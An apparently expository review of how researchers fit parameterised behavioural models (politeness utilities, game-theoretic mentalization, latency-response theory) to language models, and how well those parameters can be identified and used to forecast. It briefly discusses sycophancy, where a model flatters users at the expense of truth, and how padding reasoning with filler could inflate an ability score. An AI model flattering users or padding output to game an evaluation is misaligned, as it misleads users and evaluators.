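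$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha\big[\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u,\phi)\big]\Big)$$

The informational utility $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability a listener would give to the true rating after hearing the phrase. The social utility $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the rating the listener would expect. The presentational utility $U_{\text{pre}}$ increases with how strongly the phrase suggests that the speaker has a particular mix $\phi$ of goals, where $\phi = 1$ is purely informative and $\phi = 0$ is purely kind. The three weights are proportions that sum to 1, and $\alpha$ is the sensitivity. To work out what a listener would infer, Murthy and colleagues also asked each language model whether each phrase fitted each rating.

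A simplified case shows how answers determine the parameters. Leave out presentation and allow two phrases:

| Phrase | Listener's probability of 1 star | Listener's probability of 5 stars | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | 2% | 60% | 4.5 |
| "Not amazing" | 30% | 2% | 2 |

Suppose a language model calls a one-star cake "not amazing" 55% of the time. Equal weights on information and kindness with $\alpha = 2$ would produce that figure, but so would a weight of 0.6 on information with $\alpha = 0.32$. Answers about a five-star cake would distinguish the two settings, because the first predicts "amazing" 99.7% of the time and the second only 73%. The researchers therefore need answers for a range of ratings.

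Murthy and colleagues fitted the full model to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. $\phi$ was 0.23 higher with a small reasoning budget than without reasoning, and 0.21 higher with a medium budget. Instructions to be informative or to make someone feel good moved the parameters in the expected directions, but further than they had in people. When told to make someone feel good, the systems had a low $\phi$, a high weight on presentation and low weights on information and actual kindness. The researchers had predicted that this combination would indicate sycophancy, or flattering users at the expense of the truth.

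The behavioural model predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03 using the inferred parameters and 0.06 using random ones. Random parameters are a weak baseline, since a simple table of how often each system had used each phrase for each rating would probably also beat them. The held-out answers also came from the same combinations of system, instruction and reasoning budget as the fitting data.

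Accurate predictions are not enough to support the finding about sycophancy. When a speaker wants to seem kind, the social and presentational utilities both favour flattering phrases, so moving weight from one to the other may hardly change the answers. A recovery study with simulated sycophants would show whether eight phrases and five ratings are enough to separate the two utilities. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters of such a complex model can be hard to infer reliably, and that their fitting method may give unstable or biased results when computing resources are limited. They also note that the list of goals comes from studies of people and may not be the best one for language models.

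### Fifty copies of one player

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 language model agents, each a separate run of one of four models. Mentalization means working out what others believe and intend. In one of two games, an employee chooses each round whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. People and agents played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer program.

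The researchers fitted several models of the player. The simplest learns which action has paid off. The most sophisticated, called influence play, updates the believed probability $q$ that the employer will not inspect:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,\delta^{\text{employer}}_t + \kappa\,\delta^{\text{self}}_t$$

Here $\delta^{\text{employer}}$ is the player's surprise at the employer's last move, and $\delta^{\text{self}}$ is how surprised the employer should be at the player's last move. The parameter $\kappa$ measures how much the player takes into account that the employer is watching. With $\kappa = 0$, the player tracks only the employer's moves, a strategy called fictitious play.

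Among people, the parameters were linked to behaviour as expected. People with a higher $\kappa$ switched between working and shirking more often and earned more, and those with a higher $\eta$ followed the employer's last move more closely. Among copies of the same language model, these links were weaker and only partly present, because the copies' estimated parameters were nearly identical. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0, at which a language model nearly always produces its most probable next word. Sohail and colleagues conclude that the links are interpretable only for people.

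As in the recovery example, a correlation across nearly identical cases will be low or erratic even if every estimate is accurate, so the weak links are not evidence that $\kappa$ is meaningless for a language model. But fifty copies provide little more evidence about the parameter than one does. To test the link, researchers would need agents that differ more from one another, for instance because they run on different models or follow different instructions.

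Sohail and colleagues also let each group's best-fitting model play the game by itself. Some of the agents had a prompt that asked them to predict the employer's move before choosing:

| Players | Best-fitting model | Rounds worked | Rounds worked when the fitted model plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | 33.6% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | 34.3% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek, asked to predict | Fictitious play | 39.6% | 34.2% |
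| DeepSeek | Learning from payoffs | 1.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Learning from payoffs | 4.8% | 59.1% |

In the last two rows, the model with the best predictive score fails completely. The score measures predictions of single choices given the player's real history, and DeepSeek's history was almost all shirking. When the fitted model predicts from its own simulated choices instead, it gradually shifts towards working. Yu and Huang's chaotic network showed a similar gap between predicting the next step and predicting a long run, although its parameters were nearly correct.

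The names of the fitted models can also mislead. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked to predict first, influence play, the most sophisticated strategy, described it best, yet its stated predictions of the employer's moves were right less often than chance. Asking DeepSeek for predictions changed its play in opposite directions in the two games. It moved from learning by payoffs to tracking its opponent in the inspection game, and from a model that infers how deeply the opponent reasons to plain fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors.

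For rock-paper-scissors, Sohail and colleagues report good to excellent parameter recovery for each group's winning model. Such tests don't show that the model is right. Two models of how GPT-5 reasons about its opponent fitted equally well before a penalty for complexity. One scored worse after the penalty, but the researchers used it to describe GPT-5's beliefs because only that model estimates them for every round.

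### Ability and the length of reasoning

Item-response models come from educational testing, where they separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, add the length of the reasoning that a language model writes before answering. For language model $i$ and question $j$, with some of the symbols changed here,

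$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_j\theta_i + b_j), \qquad \log(\text{length}) = m_j - c_j\tau_i + \text{noise}$$

where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\theta$ is ability and $\tau$ is speed. The parameter $a_j$ measures how sharply a question separates strong from weak models, $b_j$ how easy it is, $m_j$ how much reasoning it typically takes, and $c_j$ how much the length depends on speed. Ability and speed have a correlation of $\rho$ across language models.

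The products $a_j\theta_i$ and $c_j\tau_i$ create the same trade-off as in the softmax rule. Xu and colleagues remove it by setting the standard deviations of ability and speed to 1. They prove that the question parameters and $\rho$ are identifiable if at least three questions have a nonzero $a$ and at least three have a nonzero $c$. The sums of the $a$s and of the $c$s must also be positive, because otherwise reversing the sign of both ability and every $a$ would leave the model's predictions unchanged.

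The reasoning lengths show why it takes three. Language models that are slow on one question tend to be slow on others, and the covariance between the log lengths for two questions is the product of their $c$s. If the covariance is 0.42, the $c$s could be 0.6 and 0.7 or 0.5 and 0.84. A third question adds two more covariances, say 0.48 and 0.56. Then

$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.42 \times 0.48}{0.56} = 0.36$$

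so $c_1$ is 0.6, and the others must be 0.7 and 0.8.

In a simulation with 50 questions and known parameters, the errors in the estimates of the question parameters and $\rho$ shrank as the number of simulated language models rose from 100 to 500. The new model also recovered ability more accurately than the standard one, which ignores length. Since the new model had generated the data, the comparison shows how much length helps when its assumptions are true.

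Those assumptions affect what "ability" means. On a set of 30 competition problems, one version of the language model Qwen3 solved 15 with an average of 5,168 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and another solved 14 with 5,922. The new model reverses the standard model's ranking and gives the second version the higher ability estimate, because stronger language models in the sample generally reasoned at greater length. If a developer made a language model pad its reasoning with filler, its estimated ability under the new model would rise without any more correct answers, so the ability parameter can be the wrong thing to reward even when it is perfectly identifiable.

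### Asking for both

The choice of criterion matters even more when a program searches for behavioural models automatically, because the search will exploit any weakness in the score. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) have a language model write candidate models of human choice as short programs, keep the best and revise them. The score, where lower is better, combines the fit to the second half of each person's choices with a penalty for every parameter.

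Candidate programs must also give the same prediction for the same inputs, and they may not use the choice they predict or anything that happens after it. If some of a program's parameters are strongly correlated with one another or hardly vary between people, the language model then tries to simplify the program. The simpler version replaces the original if it scores about as well.

In one planning task, the full system had an average held-out score of 221, where lower is better. Without the rules and the simplifying step, the average was 158, so anyone selecting by held-out score alone would have preferred the system without them. But nearly 18% of the candidates accepted in those runs gave different predictions for identical inputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting.

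The criteria for parameters are useful but less direct than a recovery study, which compares estimates with known values. They would also need adapting for language models. All the parameters in Sohail and colleagues' copies varied very little, so a rule that removes parameters with little variation would remove every one. Two parameters can also be correlated because the traits they represent are correlated, rather than because the data can't separate them.

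The search can find alternatives to a standard explanation. In a task where the best of three options changes every 15 rounds, the standard account assumes that people learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. The search found a model with a single learning rate, in which people gradually forget the value of options they haven't chosen. This model predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the longer they will take to adopt it when it becomes the best one. Testing that prediction directly in an experiment would be more informative than a small difference in score.

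### Forecasting answers to new questions

Forecasting alone doesn't require a model with named parameters. The rule "it always shirks" correctly predicts DeepSeek's choice in 98.6% of rounds of the inspection game, and it would have forecast another game under the same prompt far better than the fitted learning model did. A large neural network trained on a language model's past answers could learn subtler rules.

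Xu and colleagues tested forecasts on 100 competition problems. They estimated the problem parameters from the results of 100 language models. They then estimated the ability of each of 28 other language models from 80 of the problems and forecast its results on the remaining 20. The average gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 if correct, 0 if not) was 0.183, compared with 0.269 for the standard model.

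This measure rewards overconfidence. If a language model solves a problem 80% of the time, an accurate forecast of 0.8 has an average gap of 0.32, while a forecast of 1 has an average gap of 0.2. A lower average gap therefore doesn't establish that the probabilities are better. The problems were also new only to the 28 language models, since each problem's difficulty had already been estimated from the answers of the other 100. A problem that no language model had attempted would have no $a_j$ or $b_j$ to put into the formula.

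Changing the prompt can be a much harder test. When the prompt asked DeepSeek to predict the employer's move, the share of rounds in which it worked rose from 1.4% to 39.6%, so the accuracy of the rule "it always shirks" fell from 98.6% to 60.4%. Yee and Koh's change of investor would similarly reverse the answer to some coin flips. Under the straight-line formula, a model with a $\lambda$ of 1.9 accepts a coin flip to win 250 dollars or lose 100, while a model with a $\lambda$ of 3 refuses it.

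Researchers can test explanations the same way. They show a reader the explanation of one answer, change the question, and ask the reader to predict the new answer. A second reader predicts the new answer without the explanation, because some answers are easy to guess anyway. If the explanation is that a language model refused a bet on a coin flip because it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the reader should predict that it will accept once the prize is more than twice the loss. If the model actually refuses all gambling, raising the prize that far will show that the explanation is wrong, but rewording the original offer will not.

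Calling a parameter "loss aversion" implies more than that it predicts choices about coin flips. Yee and Koh propose that a parameter should rise steadily with the strength of the instruction meant to raise it, stay stable when the same question is asked in equivalent ways, and agree with related measures. For example, a loss-averse investor should also tend to hold on to shares that have fallen in price. These are sensible requirements in addition to recovery from simulated data. One successful instruction is not enough, because in their own results the loss-averse prompt also made the language models' valuations follow arbitrary starting numbers more closely, so it evidently changed more than $\lambda$.

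Researchers can best test a model's forecasts by holding out whole conditions, for example by fitting the model to some prompts and predicting the answers to another, or fitting it to one version of the system and predicting the next. Holding out ten of fifty near-identical copies tests almost nothing, because the other forty give nearly the same answers. Versions of a system can differ a good deal. Murthy and colleagues followed eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method, and found that the politeness parameters changed most in the first quarter of training. A forecast from a model fitted that early could soon have been out of date.
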